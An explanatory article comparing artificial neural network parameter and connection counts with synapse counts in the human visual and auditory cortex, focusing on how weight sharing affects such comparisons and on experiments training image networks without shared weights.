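# Parameter counts and synapse counts: how weight sharing and parallel processing affect comparisons between neural networks and the brain

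## Counting parameters, connections and synapses

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple arithmetic units that pass numbers to one another. Its behavior depends on stored values that training adjusts. The design is loosely based on the brain, where nerve cells (neurons) influence one another through contact points called synapses. Because of this resemblance, people who want to know how far AI systems are from human abilities often compare the number of stored values in a network with the number of synapses in a brain or part of one. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), for instance, starts with a count of neurons and synapses to compare with large machine learning systems.

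Image and audio models perform well with thousands of times fewer parameters than the corresponding parts of the human brain have synapses. One possible reason is that a computer can store a parameter once and use it in thousands of places, while a brain needs a separate synapse for each place. How much of the gap this explains is an open question, and any answer depends on counting the same kind of thing in models and brains.

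### Units, weights and synapses

A unit with three inputs might receive the values 0.5, 1 and 2. It multiplies each input by a stored number called a weight, say 0.8, −0.1 and 0.3, and adds the products to get 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.9. Usually it then adds another stored number, called its bias, and passes the total through a simple curve that flattens extreme values. The result goes on to other units. Most networks arrange their units in layers. The first layer might hold the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the last might hold a score for each possible label.

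Multiplying by a weight and adding the product to a running total is called a multiply-add, and engineers measure a network's computation by counting these steps. The unit above performs three multiply-adds. It also has three connections, each of which is one use of a weight to pass a signal from one unit to another. A parameter is a stored number that training adjusts, either a weight or a bias. In the simplest networks, every connection has its own weight, so the numbers of connections and parameters are nearly equal. With weight sharing, the program uses one stored weight for many connections, so a network can have many more connections than parameters.

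A synapse is a physical contact through which one neuron affects another. It is like a connection because it joins one particular cell to another, and like a parameter because it has its own strength, which experience can change. Comparisons with AI often treat each synapse as one parameter without saying which similarity they rely on. *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs* (2020), interview notes from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, compares the 175 billion trainable parameters of the language model GPT-3 with the human brain's 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, or roughly 570 to 5,700 synapses per parameter. It makes the comparison explicitly conditional on synapses being relevantly similar to connections between units. But the 175 billion figure counts parameters, and GPT-3 is a transformer, a type of network that applies the same weights to every piece of a text,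 so it has more connections than parameters whenever it reads more than one piece.

### Three ways to wire a layer

How far the two counts diverge depends on the wiring. Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, set out the options for the simplest case, a single row of N input units feeding a single row of N output units. Write $x_j$ for the value of input unit j and $z_i$ for the value of output unit i, and leave out biases and curves. Then the general rule is

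$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\, x_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input j to output i. If every weight can be nonzero, the layer is fully connected and has N² weights. With 1,000 units in each row, it has a million weights.

A locally connected layer follows the same formula, but each output unit receives signals only from inputs near its own position, and all other weights are zero. If each output receives signals from three neighbouring inputs and still has its own weight for each, the number of weights falls from a million to about 3,000.

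Convolution adds one more restriction:

$$z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{i-j}\, x_j$$

The weight now depends only on the difference between the two positions. The weight from input 4 to output 5 equals the weight from input 704 to output 705, because both differences are 1. The layer therefore stores only three numbers, which form a filter that the program slides along the row. It still has the same 3,000 or so connections as the locally connected layer.

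In an image network the row becomes a two-dimensional map, and each position on the map holds several values, called channels, each recording how strongly a feature is present there. A layer of ordinary size might have a map of 56 by 56 positions, 64 input channels, 64 output channels, and filters that cover 3 by 3 positions. To compute one output channel at one position, the layer needs 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. For all 64 output channels it needs 36,864, and a convolutional layer stores only those. A locally connected layer needs a separate set at each of the 3,136 positions, and a fully connected layer needs a weight for every pairing of its 200,704 inputs with its 200,704 outputs.

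| Wiring of the layer | Parameters (without biases) | Connections | Connections per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 36,864 | about 116 million | 3,136 |
| Locally connected | about 116 million | about 116 million | 1 |
| Fully connected | about 40 billion | about 40 billion | 1 |

The figure of 116 million includes some connections that don't exist, where part of a filter extends past the edge of the map. Excluding them lowers the count to about 113 million, which is not a substantial difference.

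The convolutional layer needs much less storage than the locally connected one but the same amount of arithmetic, since both perform one multiply-add per connection. The ratio in the last column equals the number of positions on the map, so it is not a fixed property of convolution. Running the same filters over a map of 112 by 112 positions raises the number of connections to about 462 million, while the number of parameters stays at 36,864. A convolutional network's ratio of connections to parameters therefore means little without the size of its images.

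### The handwritten-digit network of 1989

In *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained an early practical network of this kind, with several layers, to read digits from envelopes that had passed through the post office in Buffalo, New York. The network took in images of 16 by 16 pixels and gave a score to each of the ten digits. The researchers shared weights to reduce the number of free parameters relative to the number of connections, as far as they could without taking away too much of the network's computing power. They reasoned that a network with fewer free parameters is more likely to read new digits correctly.

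| Layer | Units | Connections | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 256 | – | – |
| First hidden layer (5 × 5 filters) | 768 | 19,968 | 1,068 |
| Second hidden layer (5 × 5 filters) | 192 | 38,592 | 2,592 |
| Third hidden layer (fully connected) | 30 | 5,790 | 5,790 |
| Output layer (fully connected) | 10 | 310 | 310 |
| Whole network | 1,256 | 64,660 | 9,760 |

The first hidden layer consists of 12 maps of 8 by 8 units, and each map has one filter of 25 weights, for a total of 300 shared weights. The layer's other 768 parameters are biases, which the designers did not share and also counted as connections. Excluding biases, each weight is used in 64 connections in the first hidden layer and 16 in the second, one for each position on the map. In the last two layers, each weight is used in one connection.

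The network as a whole has 6.6 connections per parameter, far below the 64 of its first layer, because the two fully connected layers hold over 60 percent of the parameters and under 10 percent of the connections. Such averages can mislead in either direction, so it is safer to calculate the unshared count, the number of weights the network would need if every connection had its own. For this network, the unshared count is 64,660.

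Later networks vary widely in how much weight sharing reduces their parameter counts. LeCun (2006) described a network that recognised objects from pairs of 96 by 96 pixel images, with 90,857 parameters and 3,901,162 connections, or about 43 connections per parameter. In *Learning in the Machine*, Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2020) gave every position its own filters in two convolutional networks. The first, a digit reader, grew about tenfold, from about 1.2 million parameters to 12.1 million. The second, which sorted small photographs, grew a little over threefold, from 6.4 million to 21.7 million. The factors differ because only the convolutional layers grow when weights are no longer shared.

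The 1989 experiments hint that the number of connections may matter for performance, not only the number of parameters. LeCun and colleagues also trained a fully connected network with a single hidden layer of 40 units. It had 10,690 connections, each with its own parameter, so it had slightly more parameters than the convolutional network but only about a sixth as many connections. It misread 8.1 percent of the test digits, against 5.0 percent for the convolutional network. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of connections, though, because the convolutional network also had useful knowledge built in, namely that a stroke worth detecting in one corner of the image is worth detecting in another.

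Neither count determines how well a network performs. When the AI researcher Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network in 2022, using similar digits because the original data was lost, it misread 4.09 percent of the test set. Better training methods, including the use of slightly shifted copies of the training images, reduced that to 1.59 percent without adding parameters or connections. Karpathy estimated that the original network performed about 64,000 multiply-adds per image, which matches its number of connections, and that image networks in 2022 had a few billion parameters and performed around a trillion multiply-adds. By those rough figures, the average number of times a network uses each parameter per image has risen from under seven to hundreds.

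### Why neurons cannot share weights

A synapse changes its strength in response to local signals, so Pogodin and colleagues hold that real neurons cannot share weights, because a neuron cannot read the strength of a distant synapse and set its own to match. Ott and colleagues argue that even if two distant synapses started exactly equal, it would be very hard to keep them equal while learning alters them and microscopic disturbances affect each one separately.

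Convolution in a brain would require many neurons to have exactly the same weights, and Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*, see no empirical support for that. They consider the other half of the design, in which each neuron samples a small area of the visual field, quite realistic. Neurons that receive similar patterns may still end up with roughly similar weights.

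A computer avoids this problem because, during training, it calculates how the weight should change at each of the 3,136 positions, adds up the corrections, and applies the total to one stored number. Whatever the filter learns from the top left of an image is immediately available at the bottom right. Ott and colleagues distinguish two effects of sharing. It reduces how many numbers the computer has to store and adjust, and it guarantees that the filter performs the same operation everywhere. A brain with separate synapses needs physical contacts for each position and also has to get the operation to work at each one.

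A brain can still reuse a synapse over time, because the same synapse passes one signal after another. Ott and colleagues distinguish this from sharing over space, which a brain cannot do. The counts above are all for one pass over one image, so the distinction does not affect them.

### Two directions of error

Suppose a patch of brain did exactly the job of the 56 by 56 layer, with one synapse for each connection. It would contain about 116 million synapses, but a model could do the same job with 36,864 parameters. Treating the synapse count as a parameter count would therefore overstate the patch's brain-equivalent size, which is the number of parameters a model would need to do what a brain, or part of one, does.

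A layer with 36,864 parameters would need 116 million synapses if it were built out of synapses with the same wiring. In this case the parameter count understates how large the model would be as a piece of brain. Someone who starts from the model can therefore make the opposite mistake, concluding that the layer does the work of a patch of brain with 116 million synapses using a small fraction of the machinery.

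Both errors come from the same factor of 3,136, so a comparison should correct for it only once. One can divide the synapse count by 3,136 to estimate the equivalent number of shared parameters, or multiply the layer's parameter count by 3,136 to find how many it would have without weight sharing. Doing both would make the layer look 3,136 times larger than a patch of brain that is assumed to do the same thing in the same way.

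A model's unshared count can be calculated from its wiring, but it gives the size of a literal copy, and a brain might do the same task with fewer connections. Dividing a synapse count is a riskier correction, because it assumes that the brain region repeats one computation in many places. A commenter on *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that convolutional networks are like the visual cortex after heavy compression by weight sharing. The commenter expects the scope for such compression to be greatest at the lowest levels of vision, where the same features appear throughout an image, and to fall steeply at more abstract levels. The 1989 network follows this pattern by design, using each weight 64 times in the first layer, 16 times in the second and once in later layers. In parts of the brain where neurons in different places have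 learned usefully different things, a model cannot replace them with one shared filter, so the raw synapse count may be a much more accurate basis for comparison.

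## The human visual cortex compared with image models

An informal 2022 estimate quantified the gap between image models and the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that handles sight. Its author used crude inputs and expected the result to be off by up to a factor of 10 or 100, but the estimate is a good starting point because each step is simple enough to check.

### The 2022 estimate

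The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex. Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, have between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses each. This estimate uses 1,000 for every cortical neuron, partly because the other types probably have fewer synapses and partly because the number is easy to work with. That gives the cortex 16 trillion synapses. The estimate also assumes that about 30 percent of the cortex serves vision, though anything from 15 to 40 percent would be acceptable. The visual cortex should therefore have 3 to 5 billion neurons and 3 to 5 trillion synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, a model that sees as well as a person should need 3 to 5 trillion parameters.

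The image models of 2022 were much smaller. The author compared the estimate with networks that label photographs and with two programs that generate pictures from written descriptions.

| Model | Parameters, as given in 2022 | Synapses in visual cortex per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Typical photograph-labelling network | about 100 million | 30,000–50,000 |
| Stable Diffusion | about 900 million | 3,300–5,600 |
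| DALL-E 2 | 12 billion | 250–420 |

The last row is the least reliable. Its figure of 12 billion parameters is for the first DALL-E, not the second, and the author suspected that most of those parameters were used for language. In the other two rows, the gap would remain even if the synapse count were wrong by a factor of 100.

Hearing gives a similar result. The auditory cortex takes up about 7 percent of the cortex, which the author converted to 700 million to 1 billion neurons and 700 billion to 1 trillion synapses. Whisper, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, transcribes recordings with nearly human accuracy. The 2022 estimate gave its size as 1.2 billion parameters, though the largest version has about 1.55 billion. Using the larger figure, the auditory cortex has roughly 450 to 650 synapses per Whisper parameter. Transcription is only part of what the auditory cortex does, since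 it also helps people locate sounds and recognise tunes.

The same method gave an estimate for the brain's language areas that was about the size of the largest language models of the time. That made the gaps in vision and hearing look odd. Image models seemed much closer to human ability than we would expect if they were three or four orders of magnitude too small.

### Checking the neuron and synapse counts

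The figure of 16 billion cortical neurons is reasonably consistent with published counts. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) reviews counts based on stereology, in which researchers count cells in systematically chosen samples of tissue and scale up to the full volume. In 94 Danish adults, the neocortex, which makes up nearly all of the human cortex, averaged 19 billion neurons in women and 23 billion in men, with individuals ranging from 14.7 billion to 32 billion. Another review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. All of these averages are within a factor of two of 16 billion.

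The figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron agrees less well with published counts. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001) estimates an average of 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, based on electron microscope counts in samples from five young men's brains. *Aging and the human neocortex* (2003) gives about 150 trillion. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a compilation by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives 140 trillion, based on 20 billion neurons with 7,000 synapses each, and cites textbook figures from 60 to 240 trillion. Even the lowest of these is nearly four times the 16 trillion in the 2022 estimate.

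Dividing 164 trillion synapses by the male average of 23 billion neurons gives about 7,100 synapses per neuron, so 1,000 is too low by a factor of seven. The figure of 1,000 fits the whole brain better. According to AI Impacts, the average across all neurons is around 1,000 because most of them are small cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, with only a few synapses each.

*A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution* (Shapson-Coe, Januszewski and colleagues, 2024) supports this with a more direct count. It mapped about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from a 45-year-old woman to reach the source of her epilepsy. The sample held 16,087 neurons and about 150 million synapses, or roughly 9,300 synapses per neuron. But that ratio is high because neurons were sparse, about a third less dense than earlier microscope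 studies had found. Synapses were sparse too. At the same density, a neocortex of 514 cubic centimetres, the average for men in the Danish data, would have only about 75 trillion synapses. The sample included some white matter, which has few synapses, so the true figure for cortex alone should be somewhat higher. Total synapse counts are probably uncertain by a factor of about two.

### Why visual neurons have fewer synapses

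An average number of synapses per neuron for the whole cortex may be too high for the visual areas, where neurons are closer together but synapses are not correspondingly denser. In the Danish men, the occipital lobe at the back of the head, where cortical processing of vision begins, had 67 million neurons per cubic centimetre, against 37 million in the frontal lobe. *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* cites a density of 0.45 synapses per cubic micrometre in one layer of the human primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, and between 0.4 and 0.5 in most of the other cortical areas it compares.

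If the same volume holds more neurons but no more synapses, each neuron has fewer synapses on average. *Multi-scale account of the network structure of macaque visual cortex* applies this reasoning to the macaque monkey and uses a figure of 3,950 synapses per neuron for the primary visual cortex, the lowest among the visual areas. This figure is the midpoint of two measurements, 2,300 and 5,600.

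An average man's occipital lobe has a volume of 64 cubic centimetres and contains 4.2 billion neurons. There are at least three ways to estimate its number of synapses. The macaque figure of 3,950 synapses per neuron gives 17 trillion. Assuming that the neocortex's 164 trillion synapses are spread evenly gives 20 trillion, and the density measured by microscope, 0.45 synapses per cubic micrometre, gives 29 trillion.

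The visual cortex also extends beyond the occipital lobe. Van Essen (2003), in *Organization of Visual Areas in Macaque and Human Cerebral Cortex*, writes that the visual areas of mammals occupy a large fraction of the cortex, which is compatible with 30 percent but doesn't establish it. Anatomists have estimated that the human visual cortex has 4 to 6 billion neurons, which is consistent with 30 percent of 16 billion. At 3,950 synapses each, those neurons would have 16 to 24 trillion synapses, less than 30 percent of 164 trillion, which is 49 trillion.

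The visual cortex therefore seems more likely to have 15 to 50 trillion synapses than 3 to 5 trillion. The higher estimate widens the gap with Stable Diffusion to roughly 17,000 to 56,000 synapses per parameter. For hearing, 7 percent of 164 trillion synapses is about 11 trillion, or about 7,000 for each parameter in Whisper.

### A smaller figure in 2023

In 2023, the same author recalled having put the visual cortex at around 100 billion parameters, possibly more, and described the gap with the best image models as two orders of magnitude. The 2022 text gives 3 to 5 trillion for the visual cortex, which is 30 to 50 times as much. It gives 100 billion to 1 trillion for the hippocampus and the basal ganglia.

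If the visual cortex had 100 billion synapses, it would have only about 110 for every parameter in Stable Diffusion. One ordinary inefficiency in the brain or one clever trick in the model could explain that ratio. A ratio between 3,300 and 5,600 probably needs a larger cause or several smaller ones, and the anatomical counts make the ratio higher still. No measurement supports the figure of 100 billion, so it is safer to treat it as misremembered than as a correction.

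### Possible explanations

In 2022 the author suggested two reasons for the gap. One was that image models have architectural advantages the brain can't match, namely that convolutional networks share weights and transformers can predict all parts of a sequence in parallel. The other was that the brain has the harder job of interpreting and imagining moving scenes as well as still pictures.

By 2023 the list of possible explanations for why image models are smaller than the visual cortex had grown to five, ranked roughly by plausibility. The first was that the visual cortex has a harder job, and the second was weight sharing. The third was that programs like Stable Diffusion build up a picture by running the same network many times, which might let a small network do the work of a larger one.

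The last two explanations, both of which the author thought unlikely, concern language models. Perhaps small language models already match human ability with language, but spread it across so much internet content that they seem less capable. Or perhaps developers train language models so inefficiently that much smaller ones could perform as well. In either case, a brain would need many more synapses than a good model needs parameters for language as well as for vision.

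The 2022 text's discussion of data suggests another possible explanation. A larger network can partly make up for having fewer examples to learn from, so a brain that sees too few images might need extra synapses. The text estimates that a person sees at most 2.5 billion images, assuming 60 images per second for 80 years, but 80 years is 2.5 billion seconds, so the total should be about 150 billion. Successive images are nearly identical, so the number of useful examples is much lower. But the 2023 text's more cautious assumption of 10 images per second for 18 waking hours a day still gives about 230 million images a year. At that rate, a child of about nine has seen as many images as the 2 billion in Stable Diffusion's training set. A shortage of examples therefore seems a weak explanation for extra synapses in vision, whether or not it helps explain them in language.

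Weight sharing is easier to test than the other explanations, because its effect on a model's size follows from the wiring. The author pointed out that the retina, the primary visual cortex and the relay station between them seem to devote much of their machinery to copies of very simple filters, such as edge detectors, for different parts of the scene. A convolutional network would store each filter once. But the author doubted that weight sharing was the full explanation, because Stable Diffusion relies increasingly on transformer-like components and Whisper has only one convolutional stage, at its start.

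That doubt seems misplaced for images, because transformers share weights too. It is more reasonable for hearing, because the pieces Whisper processes are successive moments of sound. A brain can reuse its synapses over time, so it isn't obvious that the auditory cortex needs separate ones for each moment.

### ResNet-50 without weight sharing

ResNet-50, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015, is a convenient test case because nearly all of its layers are convolutional and its published design is detailed enough to count every connection. It takes in a photograph of 224 by 224 positions and sorts it into one of 1,000 categories. Its maps become smaller and gain channels from one group of layers to the next. The earlier example, a layer with 56 by 56 positions and 36,864 parameters, occurs three times in the second group.

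| Part of the network | Positions on the map | Parameters | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 12,544 | 9,408 | 118 million |
| Second group | 3,136 | 213,000 | 668 million |
| Third group | 784 | 1.2 million | 951 million |
| Fourth group | 196 | 7.1 million | 1,387 million |
| Fifth group | 49 | 14.9 million | 732 million |
| Final layer | 1 | 2.0 million | 2 million |
| Whole network | – | 25.5 million | 3.86 billion |

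Biases and scaling values bring the number of parameters to 25.6 million. In the original design, the network performs 3.86 billion multiply-adds per image, one for each connection. A common later variant shrinks its feature maps slightly later in the network and performs 4.09 billion. In both versions, each parameter is used in 150 to 160 connections on average. Without weight sharing, the network would have about 4 billion parameters.

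That average is much lower than the 3,136 uses per weight in the example layer, because almost 60 percent of ResNet-50's parameters are in the fifth group, where the map has only 49 positions.

Based on the 2022 estimate of 3 to 5 trillion synapses, the visual cortex has 120,000 to 200,000 synapses for each parameter in ResNet-50. Weight sharing accounts for a factor of about 160 in this ratio. When each use of a shared weight is counted as a separate connection, the visual cortex still has 750 to 1,250 synapses per connection.

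### An image with a million positions

This comparison is unfair to the brain because ResNet-50's input image is small, at 224 by 224 positions. Each human optic nerve has about a million fibres, roughly 20 times the image's 50,176 positions. Running the network on an image with a million positions would increase its connections from about 4 billion to about 80 billion, or roughly 3,100 per parameter.

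| Synapses in the visual cortex | Per parameter | Per connection, ordinary image | Per connection, million-position image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion (as recalled in 2023) | 3,900 | 25 | 1.3 |
| 3–5 trillion (2022 estimate) | 120,000–200,000 | 750–1,250 | 40–60 |
| 15–50 trillion (anatomical counts) | 590,000–2 million | 3,800–12,500 | 190–630 |

How much of the gap weight sharing explains depends largely on the synapse count used. With the figure of 100 billion, sharing would explain almost all of it. With the 2022 estimate, it explains about three and a half of the five orders of magnitude, and with the anatomical counts, three and a half of about six. The anatomical counts are the best supported, and they imply that the visual cortex has a few hundred times as many synapses as a ResNet-50 of matching resolution would have connections without weight sharing.

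### How firm the remainder is

ResNet-50's connection count is exact, but scaling it from 50,176 positions to a million fibres is rough. The network receives three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue, whereas a nerve fibre carries a single signal. Measured in signals instead of positions, a million fibres are only about 6.6 times ResNet-50's input, so the unshared count rises to about 26 billion instead of 80 billion, and the remaining gap is three times as large. Counting the fibres from both eyes halves the gap, but the two eyes see mostly the same scene, and a network might not need to process everything twice.

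A comparison with macaques gives reason to doubt that the number of positions determines the size of the visual cortex at all. A macaque has about 1.5 million optic nerve fibres per eye, about 50% more than a human, yet its visual cortex has at most about a fifth of the surface area of the human one, with a similar density of neurons. The human visual cortex is therefore at least seven times as large per fibre. The human brain must do more with each signal, perhaps in preparation for reading and language.

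This matters for the comparison with ResNet-50, because macaques also recognise objects well. If a fifth of the human synapse count is enough for that, and the macaque's extra fibres raise the unshared count by half, the remaining gap drops from a factor of 190–630 to a factor of 25–85. This is a rough estimate, because it assumes that synapses are as dense in macaques as in humans. Still, it suggests that much of the remaining gap is due to what the human visual cortex does beyond ResNet-50's task.

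The choice of model is also uncertain. A labelling network with 100 million parameters that reused each one as often as ResNet-50 does would have about 310 billion connections at a million positions. The anatomical synapse counts would then be 50 to 160 times the number of connections. The only obvious reason to choose the smaller ResNet-50 is that it is easier to analyse. Neither network matches human vision, and a model that did might be larger still.

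The comparison also treats each synapse as a separate connection, though two neurons sometimes share several. In the temporal cortex sample, Shapson-Coe and colleagues found that over 96 percent of the links between an axon (a neuron's output fibre) and a receiving cell had only one synapse. Their automated tracing often broke axons into pieces, so links with several synapses are probably more common than this. In one axon they checked by hand, 72 percent of the receiving cells had one synapse, 16 percent had two, and a single cell had 53. Counting links instead of synapses would shrink the gap a little, but not by a factor of ten.

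Synapses are also noisy and probably store only a few bits each, fewer than the 32 bits that programmers traditionally used for a parameter. If a brain needs several synapses to do the work of one precise weight, that would explain more of the remaining gap. But neurons can also perform more complicated operations than the units in ResNet-50, which would make the gap larger.

Finally, the figure of 80 billion assumes that the weights are already right at every position. A brain has to learn the weights at each position separately, and artificial networks that learn this way tend to be less accurate. A brain might need more than 80 billion synapses to make up for the lost accuracy, so weight sharing could explain more of the gap than a count of connections shows.

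## Image networks trained without weight sharing

A locally connected network can compute anything its convolutional counterpart can, because copying each shared filter to every position gives the same outputs. If it is less accurate, the cause must be its training. The larger the drop in accuracy, the further the earlier figure of 80 billion connections might be below the number a brain needs.

### One filter, thousands of examples

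In a convolutional layer with 56 by 56 positions, each photograph gives a shared filter 3,136 small patches to learn from. Without sharing, each position has its own filter, which gets only one patch per photograph. Thousands of photographs might go by before a dog's ear appears in the top left corner, and what the filter there learned from it would not help the filter next to it. Patches from the same photograph resemble one another, so 3,136 of them provide less information than 3,136 independent examples, but far more than a single patch.

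Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, proved how much weight sharing can matter in an artificial task. Each input consists of k patches of d numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, contains either a fixed pattern or its negative, with added noise. The other patches contain only noise. The network has to classify the input by whether it contains the pattern or its negative. The task resembles recognising a cat that can appear anywhere against an irrelevant background.

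| Network | Examples needed, leaving out constants and logarithms | With k = 100 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | at most k + d | 200 |
| Locally connected | at least k × d | 10,000 |
| Fully connected | at least k² × d | 1,000,000 |

All three numbers also grow in proportion to the variance of the noise. A locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately for each patch. Among m examples, the pattern appears in any particular patch about m/k times, and learning d numbers takes a number of examples proportional to d, so m must be proportional to k × d. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which inputs belong to the same patch, so for each patch it has to search among all k × d inputs, which multiplies the number of examples needed by another factor of k. A convolutional network learns one pattern from all m examples, so one would expect it to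 need about d of them. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that the additional k comes from their analysis of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce errors.

The convolutional network stores d weights and the locally connected one stores k × d, so sharing reduces the number of parameters by a factor of k. In this task, sharing can also reduce the data needed by a factor of kd/(k + d), which is always below k but approaches it when d is much larger than k.

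The proof relies on strong assumptions. The networks have a single hidden layer with k units, every input contains exactly one pattern, and the noise in each number is independent of the rest. The lower limits apply only to training methods that would do equally well if the same rotation were applied to every input, as gradient descent does from a suitable random start. Some restriction is necessary because an unrestricted method could build a convolutional network inside a fully connected one.

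*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) drops the assumption that different positions are unrelated. In its model, a fixed convolutional network labels random inputs with P positions, and a second network learns to reproduce the labels, seeing each input once. When positions are unrelated, a locally connected learner goes through exactly the same stages as a convolutional one but needs P times as many examples, because each example corrects the shared filter P times and each separate filter only once.

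Neighbouring parts of a photograph are strongly related, which can shrink the advantage of weight sharing. With four positions and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the locally connected learner converged faster than the convolutional one at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. If the labels are noisy and both learners use the same small learning rate, the locally connected one also ends up with a lower error. But using the same rate puts the convolutional learner at a disadvantage, because its shared filter adds up corrections from every position and may need smaller steps. When Mori and Weber chose the best learning rate for each learner and each length of training, the locally connected one did better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs. For real images, the factor of P is therefore probably closer to the maximum saving than to a typical one,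 but longer training doesn't necessarily make up for the lack of sharing.

### Small photographs and longer training

*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (Neyshabur, 2020) compared the three kinds of wiring on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, and CIFAR-100 has the same format but 100 categories. The deep networks had eight convolutional layers, or their equivalents without weight sharing, and the shallow ones had one. Both ended in two fully connected layers. The table gives the percentage of test photographs that each network labelled correctly after 400 and 4,000 passes over the training set.

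| Network | Parameters | CIFAR-10, 400 passes | CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes | CIFAR-100, 400 passes | CIFAR-100, 4,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, convolutional | 1.45 million | 88.8 | 89.8 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| Deep, locally connected | 3.42 million | 86.1 | 86.1 | 58.6 | 55.7 |
| Deep, fully connected | 256 million | 64.8 | 63.6 | 36.6 | 35.5 |
| Shallow, convolutional | 138 million | 84.1 | 87.1 | 59.5 | 62.5 |
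| Shallow, locally connected | 147 million | 81.5 | 85.9 | 56.6 | 62.0 |
| Shallow, fully connected | 256 million | 72.8 | 78.6 | 47.7 | 51.4 |

After 400 passes, networks without weight sharing scored 3 to 5 points lower, and networks that also lacked local wiring scored another 9 to 22 points lower. The brain has local wiring, so it should avoid the larger loss. *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. One way gradient descent limits overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples) depends on each unit receiving only a small patch of the input, and it still works when every position has its own weights.

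With longer training, the gap on CIFAR-100 between networks with and without weight sharing shrank from 2.8 points to 0.5 in the shallow design. In the deep design it grew from 5.2 points to 6.6, because the locally connected network got worse with more passes over the same photographs. The shallow result is a weak test of weight sharing, since nearly all of the shallow networks' parameters are in their fully connected layers and removing sharing increases the total by only about 7 percent. On a third dataset, photographs of house numbers, the locally connected networks did as well as the convolutional ones or slightly better.

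The visual cortex processes images in many stages, so the deep networks are the more relevant comparison. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) offers a possible explanation for their difficulty. It used artificial sequences with several levels of hidden structure, which networks learn one level at a time. A locally connected network needed about as much training as a convolutional one for the first two drops in its error, which both came from learning the lowest level. It needed noticeably more training than the convolutional network for the third drop, and more again for the fourth. If images behave similarly, separate filters delay the learning of complex features more than that of simple ones.

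### Large photographs

Bartunov and colleagues found only a small gap in accuracy between networks with and without weight sharing on CIFAR-10, and suggested that an effective learning algorithm could do without sharing. The gap was wider on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A locally connected network, which does not share weights, ranked a wrong label first for 71.4 percent of the test photographs, compared with 63.9 percent for a convolutional network. The correct label was missing from the top five guesses for 49.1 percent of photographs without sharing and 40.2 percent with it.

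Neither ImageNet result was good, even by 2018 standards, partly because unshared weights take up so much memory. The researchers had to use fewer channels and layers to train the locally connected network. Its published dimensions imply about 260 million weights, whereas a convolutional network with the same layers would have about 20 million. Using small networks may also hide some of the benefit of sharing, because a network that already performs poorly has less accuracy to lose.

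Pogodin and colleagues tested a stronger design, a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) with half the usual number of channels. Based on ResNet-18's standard dimensions, this half-width version has roughly 3 million parameters with weight sharing and several hundred million without. They trained it with convolution, with separate weights, and with separate weights that they periodically made more alike by averaging.

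| Half-width ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Correct label first | Correct label in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 63.5% | 84.7% |
| Separate weights, never equalised | 46.7% | 70.0% |
| Separate weights, equalised after every batch | 61.7% | 83.1% |
| Separate weights, equalised every 10 batches | 59.3% | 81.1% |
| Separate weights, equalised every 100 batches | 54.5% | 77.7% |

Without sharing, the network lost 16.8 percentage points. Equalising after every batch (the 256 images the network processes before each adjustment of its weights) recovered about 90 percent of the loss, compared with 75 percent when equalising every 10 batches and a little under half when equalising every 100. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but a gap of nearly 17 points is too large to be due to chance.

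Part of the loss comes from the first layer, which covers the most positions. Making only that layer convolutional raised accuracy by about 5 points in both the network whose weights were never equalised and the one whose weights were equalised every 100 batches, and by about 2 points in the others. The researchers suggest that a good early processing stage such as the retina could give the brain a similar benefit.

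### Equalising weights during sleep

The periodic averaging stands in for a process that Pogodin and colleagues think a brain could carry out. In this process, filters at different positions become less alike as the network learns from images. Occasionally the network stops taking in images and enters a sleep-like phase. Neurons that should have the same filter then receive the same activity and adjust their synapses until their responses match.

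Suppose that N neurons all receive the same input pattern **x**, and that neuron i has weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and response $z_i = \mathbf{w}_i^\top \mathbf{x}$. Write $\bar{z}$ for the average response of the N neurons, $\mathbf{s}_i$ for the weights that neuron i had when the sleep phase began, and η for a small number that sets the size of each step. Each step then adds the following amount to the neuron's weights:

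$$\eta\left[(\bar{z} - z_i)\,\mathbf{x} + \gamma\,(\mathbf{s}_i - \mathbf{w}_i)\right]$$

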